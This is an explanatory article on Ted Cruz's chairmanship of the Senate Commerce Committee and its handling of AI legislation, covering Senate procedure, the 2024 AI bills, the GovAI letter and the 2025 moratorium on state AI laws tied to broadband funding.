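# Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce agenda on AI and the SANDBOX Act

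## How the Senate Commerce Committee controls AI legislation

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027). He used the post to press for light federal regulation of artificial intelligence, a federal override of state AI laws, and waivers of federal rules for AI firms through the SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025. Other senators wanted binding duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. Senate procedure largely determined what either side could achieve, and it gives a committee chair far more power to hold a bill back than to pass one.

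Cruz clerked for Chief Justice William Rehnquist and served as solicitor general of Texas before he won his Senate seat in 2012, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Designated Chairman of Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), when Democrats held the majority, he was the committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party senator. The new majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, named him chair in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Thune Hands Cruz Chairman's Gavel at Senate Commerce Committee* (2025). CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) projected that Democrats had won the Senate in November 2026. Cruz would lose the chair when they take control, because the majority party holds the chairs.

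Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. If Congress barred states from requiring safety reports from AI developers, for example, California could no longer enforce its 2025 law that requires them. A regulatory sandbox is a program in which authorities waive or modify some rules for a limited time so that firms can test products under supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016, where firms try out new services on a small number of customers. A frontier-risk bill would require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to test for, report or prevent catastrophic harm. For example, such a bill could require a company to check whether a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent before releasing it.

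### What belongs to Commerce

Rule XXV of the Senate's standing rules, as printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, gives the Commerce Committee jurisdiction over nineteen subjects, including the Coast Guard, highway safety and sports. AI is not listed, so the committee's claim to it rests on some broad entries: interstate commerce, communications, "science, engineering, and technology research and development and policy," standards and measurement, and the regulation of most consumer products and services. The same rule directs the committee to study all matters relating to science and technology and to consumer affairs. The committee's jurisdiction is wide, though the "forty percent of the economy" that Cruz, its chairman, cited in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress* is a round number.

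"Standards and measurement" may be the most important item for frontier models because it covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI testing center. The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more attention to the commercial potential of AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

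NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign AI systems and helps industry draft standards. FedScoop describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the center developed with the company Scale AI to measure how much a model helps users with knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Both the standards and developers' agreements with the center are voluntary. A bill to make the testing compulsory would most naturally start in the Senate Commerce Committee, which already handles NIST.

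The Senate Commerce Committee has both legislative and oversight jurisdiction over the Commerce Department. Legislative jurisdiction is the authority to receive bills and report them to the full Senate, while oversight jurisdiction is the authority to review, through hearings and investigations, how agencies carry out the law. The committee also vets the department's leaders. Its *Commerce Committee Approves 17 Bipartisan Bills and Advances Lutnick Nomination* records its handling of Howard Lutnick, President Trump's choice for Commerce Secretary.

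However, much of AI policy falls outside the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction. The table pairs entries in Senate Rule XXV with the kind of AI measure that would fit under each.

| Committee | Relevant subjects in Rule XXV | An AI measure that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | Civil and criminal proceedings, civil liberties, copyright, antitrust | A right to sue developers for harm |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Export controls | Limits on sales of AI chips abroad |
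| Armed Services | Common defense, military research and development | Rules for AI in weapons |
| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Organization of the executive branch, federal civil service | Rules for agencies' own use of AI |
| Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Labor standards, public health, biomedical research | Reports on jobs lost to AI |

### How a bill reaches a committee

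Under Senate Rule XVII, a new bill is referred, or assigned, to the committee with jurisdiction over its predominant subject. According to *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek 2021), the presiding officer has the formal authority to refer bills, but the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes nearly all the decisions, usually without floor discussion. The predominant subject is generally the one that takes up the most text. In Oleszek's example, a bill mainly about private and state forests goes to Agriculture even if some of its provisions affect federal land, and a bill mainly about federal forests goes to Energy and Natural Resources even if some of its provisions affect private land. Taxes are an exception, because a revenue provision of any length sends the whole bill to the Finance Committee.

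Sponsors can influence which committee receives a bill by how they write it. If a senator worried about dangerous models wrote a bill that had the Commerce Department test them, it would probably go to Cruz's committee, whereas a bill that let victims sue the developer would probably go to Judiciary, where Cruz is one member among many. This influence is limited because past referrals guide later ones, and the referral of a bill that mixes testing, liability and export rules is hard to predict. The Senate can also send one bill to two committees, at the same time or in sequence, but this is rare and normally requires unanimous consent. In 1988 it agreed to send certain National Science Foundation bills first to the committee now responsible for health and education and then to Commerce. A separate procedure lets the majority and minority leaders jointly move for such a referral, but Oleszek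 found no sign that leaders had used it between 1977, when it was adopted, and 2021.

### What the chair can and cannot do

Most bills that die in the Senate die in committee without a vote, and the chair can bring this about without giving a reason by leaving them off the agenda. According to *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, the chair has the primary say over which bills get a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The chair can also choose the starting text, which may be the bill as introduced, a substitute, or an unintroduced draft. Cruz described this power on his podcast, saying, "I can decide what bills get marked up and what bills don't," according to Broadband Breakfast.

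The chair sets the subject and date of hearings, which come before markups if the committee holds them at all. Witnesses may testify only at the committee's invitation, which the chair usually signs. Members of both parties normally agree on the witness list, but a committee may choose to hear only one point of view. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a majority of the minority members can still demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses they choose, though they seldom invoke the rule formally.

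The power to compel testimony is less secure. Each committee's rules determine who may issue a subpoena, and in early 2025 Cruz asked for the authority to do so alone. *Republicans question giving Cruz broad subpoena power* (Leonard, 2025) reported that some Republicans on the committee and the Trump administration resisted. One issue was whether Cruz could force the heads of technology companies to comply. Commerce had still not adopted its rules for the new Congress when nearly every other major investigative committee had, and *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), by the law firm Covington, named the disagreement over subpoenas as the likely reason.

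Committee members can in theory force a markup over the chair's refusal. If three members request a meeting in writing and the chair does not call it within three calendar days, a majority of the committee can. This rarely happens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preparation for Senate Committee Markup*. One reason is probably that the chair still presides and decides who speaks. In September 1997, members of the Foreign Relations Committee forced a meeting because the chair, Jesse Helms, was refusing to hold a hearing on William Weld's nomination as ambassador to Mexico. Helms used the meeting to recount the history of other nominees who had never received a hearing, and Weld withdrew within days.

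Getting a contested bill out of committee is harder for a chair than stopping one. A majority of the members must be physically present for the vote, and the yes votes cast in person must outnumber all the no votes, including those that absent members cast by proxy. The Commerce Committee began the 119th Congress with 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats. If the Democrats stayed away, Cruz needed all 15 Republicans in the room to make a majority. If the Democrats all came and voted no, a single Republican no vote would produce a tie, and the bill would fail.

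A committee chair's authority over legislation does not extend beyond the committee. He does not control a bill that the parliamentarian has sent to Judiciary or Banking, and he cannot bring his own bill to a vote of the full Senate. Any senator may technically move to take up a bill, but by long custom only the majority leader or a designee does so, according to the Congressional Research Service. Thune, the majority leader, was also a member of Cruz's committee, which gave Cruz a colleague to persuade but no control over the Senate's schedule.

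### The 60-vote threshold

A bill that reaches the Senate floor needs only a simple majority to pass, but ending debate so that the vote can take place requires more support. Under Rule XXII, three-fifths of the Senate must agree to a motion called cloture, which means 60 votes when no seat is vacant. Opponents can force a cloture vote on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. Republicans began the Congress with 53 seats, so a contested AI bill needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus even if every Republican supported it. A bill that a chair pushes through committee on party lines can therefore remain on the Senate's calendar for the rest of the Congress.

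### Ways round a committee

Unanimous consent is the quickest route. A senator asks the Senate to pass a bill, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. Party leaders usually circulate such requests to every office beforehand to check for objections. This procedure can also release a bill from a committee that has not acted, but the committee's chair can block the request by objecting. Senators can also move to discharge a committee, though under the text of Rule XVII in *How Congress Works*, the motion must wait a day before the Senate considers it. Senators can debate that motion at length, so it also runs into the 60-vote problem.

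A bill can also skip referral and go directly on the calendar, the list of measures eligible for floor action. Rule XIV requires two readings of a bill before referral, and if a senator objects to further proceedings after the second, the bill goes on the calendar instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rule XIV Procedure for Placing Measures Directly on the Senate Calendar* (2025) describes how Thune did this with a bill to pay federal employees during a government shutdown. On 9 November 2025 he asked for the first reading, requested the second, and objected to his own request. The next day the clerk read the bill again, Thune objected to further proceedings, and the bill went on the calendar. Any senator can object, but the majority leader normally does it, on his own initiative or for a colleague. One recognized purpose of the procedure is to avoid a committee's inaction.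 The leader must still call the bill up, however, and 60 votes may still be necessary. Oleszek adds that the bill would probably need the support of the committee it skipped.

An AI measure can also be attached to a must-pass bill, usually the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, or a bill that funds the government. Senate rules generally allow amendments unrelated to the bill, at least until the Senate votes to end debate. The leaders of the Armed Services committees and the party leaders in both chambers negotiate the defense bill's final text, often in private, and tend to drop provisions that might endanger its passage. They also customarily ask the chair and ranking member of the committee with jurisdiction over a provision whether they object to it. Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat,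 therefore kept some influence over AI provisions in a bill that never came before their committee.

Reconciliation is the only one of these routes that lets a contested bill avoid the 60-vote threshold. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. Each committee writes its part, and the Budget Committee combines the parts into one bill. The law caps Senate debate on that bill at 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it. A chair whose committee receives an instruction therefore has a rare chance to draft text for a bill that his party badly wants to pass and the minority cannot block.

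The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, limits reconciliation bills to budgetary matters. Any senator can challenge a provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, has a budgetary effect that is merely incidental to its policy, or falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it. The presiding officer rules on the challenge with the parliamentarian's advice. If it succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws would fail because it doesn't change federal spending or revenue. Withholding federal grants from states with such laws does affect spending, so the dispute would be over whether that effect is merely incidental to the policy.

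Senators can still remove a provision that passes this review. After the 20 hours of debate run out, they can keep offering amendments in quick succession, and striking a provision takes only a simple majority, the same as passing the bill. In one of these sessions, on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years.

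## Cruz in the minority, 2023–2024

As ranking member, Cruz could offer amendments but could not set the Commerce Committee's agenda. He explained his views on AI in statements for three of the committee's meetings, one in September 2023 and two in July 2024, and those views barely changed over that period.

### Cruz's case against early regulation

Cruz argued mainly from the history of the internet. For the 2023 hearing, he wrote that both parties chose in the 1990s to keep government out of the internet's way, and that the United States ended up with the world's most successful internet companies. Europe, he argued, made the mistake of regulating early. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, he proposed that Congress "pause before we regulate" and first work out what existing law covers. For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already prohibits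 discrimination. He opposed licenses for AI developers, a new federal agency for AI, and mandatory impact assessments.

In July 2024, Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet* that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now nearly 50 percent larger. This is weak evidence for his point, because economies grow at different rates for many reasons besides internet policy, and a comparison in dollars also changes with the exchange rate. Cruz also appealed to the 1990s in "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash," a 2024 op-ed with former senator Phil Gramm. According to Lawfare, it opened by praising President Clinton's light approach to the early internet.

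Cruz also accused large AI companies of wanting regulation because it would shield them from competitors. He said they exaggerate the danger of their own products, place former employees in agencies and congressional offices to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He called this regulatory capture in his statement of 31 July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. JD Vance, then a senator, also thought that regulation would entrench the biggest firms, according to Axios. Large companies did support the bills that Cruz was attacking. FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI* reported that OpenAI endorsed several and Google endorsed others. But companies would also endorse bills that were simply useful to them, and the most prominent bill put no duties on any developer.

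Cruz gave almost no weight to catastrophic risk. In July 2024 he called the existential dangers "all theoretical," since nobody had seen AI do such damage. That was true, but it doesn't answer people who want rules to prevent a first catastrophe. Cruz preferred narrow bills aimed at harms that had already happened. His example was the Take It Down Act, which he wrote with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would make it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and would require websites to remove them on request.

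Cruz's main target was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which gave NIST a large part in developing AI standards and led to the AI Safety Institute. Cruz thought that "supposedly-optional" guidance from officials would amount to a new system of regulation, and that federal work on bias and misinformation was a cover for policing speech. He did not ask Congress in these statements to override state AI laws, but he wanted a single national standard for data privacy because businesses faced a "patchwork" of state privacy laws. He later made the same argument about AI.

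### The July 2024 markup

Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the committee, had trouble getting AI bills to a vote. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) reports that the committee pulled several from a markup planned for May 2024. When it took them up on 31 July, it approved ten, each with sponsors from both parties. The table gives the votes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

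| Bill | Lead sponsors | Purpose | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell, Young | Put the AI Safety Institute into law | Voice |
| CREATE AI Act | Heinrich, Young | Build a shared national computing resource for AI | 19–7 |
| NSF AI Education Act | Cantwell, Moran | Fund AI scholarships and fellowships | Voice |
| VET AI Act | Hickenlooper, Capito | Have NIST write guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems | Voice |
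| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune, Klobuchar | Set transparency and risk rules for high-impact AI | Voice |
| TEST AI Act | Luján, Thune | Improve federal facilities for testing AI | Voice, in a block |
| Promoting US Leadership in Standards Act | Warner, Blackburn | Support US work on technical standards for AI | Voice, in a block |
| Small Business AI Training Act | Cantwell, Moran | Create training materials for small firms | Voice, in a block |
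| Take It Down Act | Cruz, Klobuchar | Criminalize intimate images published without consent | Voice, in a block |
| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act | Young, Schatz | Inform the public about AI's benefits and risks | Voice, in a block |

Cruz did not speak for all Republicans. According to Transformer, the bill by Thune and Klobuchar went further than the one on the AI Safety Institute because it would have required companies deploying "critical-impact" AI to carry out detailed risk assessments. Thune, the future majority leader, welcomed the committee's vote and called for "basic rules of the road" in his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024).

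Most of Cruz's amendments failed. He tried to rescind Biden's executive order, stop the president from regulating AI without explicit authority from Congress, and remove the AI Safety Institute from Cantwell's bill. The committee defeated Republican amendments mostly along party lines, according to DLA Piper. Cruz also proposed replacing the whole bill with a ten-year ban on Biden's order, Biden's AI Bill of Rights (a set of principles for AI systems), and anything similar. Axios (2024) reported that no other senator supported this. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, which was aimed at the states, the ban would have restrained the federal government.

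One of his amendments to Cantwell's bill did pass, on a voice vote. It ordered the White House to prohibit federal agencies from adopting any AI policy that promoted one of thirteen listed ideas. Most were general statements about race and sex, such as that the United States is fundamentally racist, but four concerned AI directly. For instance, agencies could not recommend that developers check a system for disparate impact before release. A system has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage even though its rules treat everyone alike. A federal agency could not have advised a company to test whether its hiring software rejected more women than men.

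Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, wrote that the amendment destroyed Cantwell's bill and gutted "any future action" by the government on AI, according to IT Brew (2024). His claim is overstated, because agencies could still have tested models for security flaws or dangerous capabilities. But the amendment would have blocked most federal advice on discrimination by AI systems. A committee spokesperson said Cantwell had accepted the amendment to avoid giving Cruz a platform and delaying the markup, and there would be many chances to fix the bill later. The amendment was still in the bill's text in December.

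### What the Future of AI Innovation Act would have done

No statute established the AI Safety Institute, so a new president could close it. MeriTalk noted that the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the executive order behind the institute. The Act would have required NIST to maintain the institute, so that only Congress could abolish it.

The institute would still have had no power to compel anyone. Under the committee's version, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), it would have helped companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI systems. It could use only public information or what developers chose to provide, and the text ruled out any new enforcement authority. The committee had also narrowed the bill that Cantwell introduced in April, removing the institute's tasks of developing guidelines for tracking harmful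 AI incidents and for preventing AI systems from violating people's rights.

A separate section would have had NIST and the Energy Department set up a joint program to test AI systems, giving priority to security risks, including the systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks and threats from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testers could have used classified facilities at the national laboratories. Developers could also have volunteered their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, for testing.

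The bill's supporters thought it would help American companies. More than 45 organizations, including technology companies and AI safety groups, urged the committee to pass it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Part of their case was foreign competition. In an October letter to Congress, quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that countries will develop technical standards for AI anyway, and that a country with its own testing body has more influence over them. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that keeping the government's AI experts in one place would also be cheaper than having every agency hire its own.

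Cruz replied that voluntary standards do not stay voluntary. This is a reasonable concern, since an agency or a court can later use a voluntary standard to judge whether a company was careful enough. The bill partly addressed it by ordering a study of federal obstacles to AI innovation that would also cover the effect of voluntary standards. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the House, was concerned about funding. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he told NOTUS. The institute was running on $10 million, and the bill provided no dedicated funding.

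### Why the bills stalled after the election

Axios (2024) reported that Congress had 24 legislative days left after the November 2024 election. Democrats wanted to use them mainly to confirm Biden's judges, and Republicans, who had won the Senate, had little reason to make a deal before January. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) had already called passage unlikely in August because so little time remained. A full debate would also have been risky, because even with all 51 members of the Democratic caucus and its four Republican cosponsors, the Future of AI Innovation Act would have been five votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

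Supporters were counting on quicker ways to pass the bills. Axios (2024) reported that Schumer, then the majority leader, was negotiating a year-end package with Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson. Mintz's *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams* (2024) reported that John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, promised in November to get five AI bills passed within weeks. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who cosponsored the House version of the institute bill, was "very optimistic" that at least part of it would pass, perhaps in the annual defense bill.

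Axios reported in December that several AI measures stayed out of must-pass bills because a few Republican senators, including Cruz, objected. His objection probably carried more weight than the others' because he was the Commerce Committee's ranking member. He said he saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who wrote the institute bill with Cantwell, said nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to it and promised to reintroduce it. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans as a group for abandoning the talks.

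The progress of Cruz's own bill, the Take It Down Act, suggests that floor time was not the only obstacle. The committee had approved it at the same July markup. On 3 December the Senate released it from the committee by unanimous consent and passed it by voice vote, according to LegiPlex. The institute bill could have passed the Senate just as quickly if no senator had objected.

Cruz's individual influence is harder to judge. The other Republican holdouts might have kept the bills out without him, and the House would also have had to agree. Cantwell did not formally report her bill to the Senate until 18 December, four and a half months after the markup. It went on the calendar that day, and FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists no further action.

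### The letter on foreign influence

On 21 November 2024, while these talks were going on, eleven organizations urged congressional leaders to finish the AI bills that committees had approved. The signatories, listed in SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024), included the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute, which both campaign on the risks of AI. The same day, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign organizations that he believed were shaping American AI policy.

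Cruz named the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit. GovAI was about to host a San Francisco conference with the UK AI Safety Institute, a British government body, on how AI companies should handle severe risks from frontier models. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organization to disclose it to the Justice Department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) presented the letter as a request for a Justice Department investigation. But in the letter itself (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz asked for documents to help his own investigation, including any registration by GovAI and the department's correspondence with it.

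Cruz pointed out that GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied officials in Washington, and that a NIST draft on the misuse of AI models cited it several times. This shows that a foreign organization was trying to influence policy. But registration depends on whether someone was acting in the United States for a foreign principal, and his evidence of that was weaker. He cited GovAI's research collaborations with the UK institute, but these do not show that the British government directed or paid for GovAI's lobbying. He might have had a better case that GovAI's American branch was acting for its British parent, but he mentioned the branch only to dismiss it as a shell with a "virtual office."

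Cruz also described the concerns behind AI safety work as disinformation, bias and environmental harm, and said that people who exaggerated them wanted to control what citizens could say. He did not discuss cyberattacks or biological weapons, which the testing program in Cantwell's bill prioritized.

GovAI said it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The article included no reply from the UK institute. The Justice Department had until 12 December to produce the documents and did not immediately say whether it would respond.

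## The attempt to freeze state AI laws, January to July 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so Cruz no longer had a federal program to oppose. Most new AI rules were now coming from state legislatures. Between May and July, Cruz and his House allies tried to freeze those laws through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the reconciliation bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

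### The May hearing

On 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee heard from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD; Michael Intrator, who runs the computing provider CoreWeave; and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. The hearing was meant to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up AI development, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025).

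According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Cruz announced that he would soon introduce a bill to create a regulatory sandbox for AI and "prevent needless state overregulation." He cited as a precedent a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes from 1998, which he credited with keeping state laws from breaking up online commerce. The comparison is loose because the moratorium covered only certain taxes, so states could still regulate online businesses in other ways. It also originally ran for three years, though Congress kept extending it.

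The witnesses mostly asked for uniform rules. Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulations" and wanted a single light-touch federal framework, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*. Intrator asked for consistent policy across all jurisdictions. When Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, though Smith added that industry usually creates standards before NIST adopts them. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He also said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous," although he had welcomed regulation at another Senate hearing two years earlier.

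Cruz was more hostile to standards than his witnesses were. He called the word "standards" a "code word for regulation," according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Cantwell complained that the committee's bipartisan AI bills had stalled the previous December because Cruz was not ready to negotiate, and she asked him to take them up again.

### The House ban

Three days after the hearing, House Republicans had a draft moratorium on state AI laws, which went much further than a sandbox. The moratorium went through several versions over the next seven weeks.

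| Date | Version | Length | States it would have bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | House committee text | 10 years | All |
| 5 June | First Senate Commerce text | 10 years | States seeking federal broadband money |
| 25 June | Revised Senate text | 10 years | States taking new broadband money, according to Cruz; states receiving any, according to Cantwell |
| 27 June | Second revision | 10 years | States taking new broadband money |
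| 30 June | Compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn | 5 years | States taking new broadband money, with wider exemptions |

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) would have stopped every state and local government from enforcing existing or future laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems." The print defined an automated decision system as any computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making," including processes based on ordinary statistics. A formula for setting car insurance premiums could qualify, even if it used nothing most people would call AI.

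The text exempted laws whose main purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. States could also have enforced general laws that treated AI the same as comparable technology. For example, a state could have used its ordinary fraud law against a company whose chatbot cheated customers, but it could not have enforced a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

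Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium during a 26-hour markup but lost 24 to 29, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said the idea came from Jay Obernolte and other members of the House's AI task force. Obernolte supported some federal involvement in AI, having cosponsored the House bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law the year before. The House approved the reconciliation bill, with the moratorium included, on 22 May.

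### The state laws at stake

The moratorium would have applied to the two leading state measures on frontier models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the Senate was negotiating. The act required the largest developers to write and publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state. The House text barred states from imposing documentation requirements on AI models, so New York could not have enforced those duties.

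The other measure, California's SB 53, mainly protected employees of AI companies who reported catastrophic risks as it stood in June. Those protections might have survived the moratorium because they regulated employers, not AI models. But the version that became law in September also required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The moratorium would have blocked those requirements for most of the next decade. No federal law imposed similar duties, so publication and reporting would have depended on the companies' own promises.

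Most of the other laws at stake had little to do with catastrophic risk. Utah required businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with generative AI. In Cruz's own state, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have jeopardized Texas's share of the new federal money, according to the Texas Tribune (2025).

### How the funding condition was meant to satisfy the Byrd rule

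The House version had little chance of surviving the Byrd rule, because a plain ban on state laws has no effect on the federal budget. House Republicans had put $500 million in the same section for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with AI. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* suggested that this money might make the ban count as budgetary. The connection was weak, because the department could buy new software whether or not Colorado enforced an AI law. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the House ban clearly incompatible with the rules.

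Cruz turned the ban into a condition on a federal grant. The text he released on 5 June used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet to places without it. The text added $500 million to the program for AI infrastructure and made states' eligibility depend on pausing their AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

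The new $500 million changed the legal question because it was an outlay, meaning money the government would actually spend, so it clearly affected the budget. Congress can attach terms to the money it spends, so the pause no longer needed a budgetary effect of its own. It instead had to be a "necessary term or condition" of the outlay, as Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws, made in order to receive the money, could count as one.

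Cruz then tied the provision more closely to spending. He reserved $25 million of the new money for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. Participating states would have to use the negotiated contracts or find terms at least as good. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that this helped the provision pass the parliamentarian's review. Democratic staff said it also helped that the Congressional Budget Office had found small budgetary effects in individual parts of the section.

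Cruz's summary of the revised text, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, gave a budgetary reason even for the length of the pause, describing ten years as consistent with the period for spending the money. When Cruz later agreed to a five-year pause, the draft shortened the spending period to about five years as well.

The provision's weakness was that its budgetary effect looked merely incidental, since the grant existed largely to make the pause possible. The parliamentarian still accepted it in a ruling announced on Saturday, 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025).

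Cruz did all this without a markup. Twelve of the committee's 13 Democrats asked him in June to hold one, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Commerce Committee Democrats Call for Regular Order*.

### How much broadband money was at risk

Cruz said the pause was optional and would apply only to states that took some of the new $500 million. Cantwell thought it would apply to the whole $42.45 billion. The difference mattered to states because the government had already formally committed the original money to them, but they still needed federal approval to spend most of it on construction.

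The 25 June text gave Cantwell a strong case. It barred the government from obligating money under "this section," the statute governing the entire program, to states that did not comply. It also let NTIA "deobligate," or take back, those states' grants, without limiting this power to the new money. Every state in the program also had to certify its compliance in its regular reports, as the Center for American Progress pointed out in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025).

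*Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a memo from Cantwell, used Utah as its example. The state had $317 million in BEAD money but had not committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Under her reading, Utah could not pay those companies until it stopped enforcing its AI disclosure law, even if it never asked for the new money.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, read the text more narrowly than Cantwell did. They thought a state that refused the new money would usually be safe. But if NTIA took back the state's original grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the pause would apply when NTIA awarded that money again. A state that accepted any new money and later broke the pause, even unintentionally, could lose its entire grant.

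Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the program, made Cruz's position harder to defend. On the day Cruz released the text, Lutnick posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating a single national standard. An optional program could create such a standard only if every state joined.

The parliamentarian had reopened her review by then. On 26 June, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Center for American Progress, she told Cruz that the text might violate the rules and advised him to rewrite it. The next day she approved the provision on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, Cruz called the issue "settled".

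The rewritten text fixed most of the problem. A state that took none of the new money no longer had to certify anything, and NTIA could not punish it for enforcing AI laws. But the government could still take back all of a state's broadband money if the state accepted new money and then broke the pause. If the new money had been divided in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have gained less than $4 million by accepting and risked losing $317 million. Few states with significant AI laws would have had good reason to take the new money.

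Cantwell still worried that the administration would not leave states a free choice. States needed Lutnick's department to approve their final broadband plans, which were due on 4 September, and she argued that he could withhold approval until they accepted the new money. Cruz's office said she was "still wrong," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). By this point Cruz had the stronger argument about the wording, while Cantwell was predicting how officials would use their leverage. Her prediction was plausible, since the department had already revoked its approval of three states' plans.

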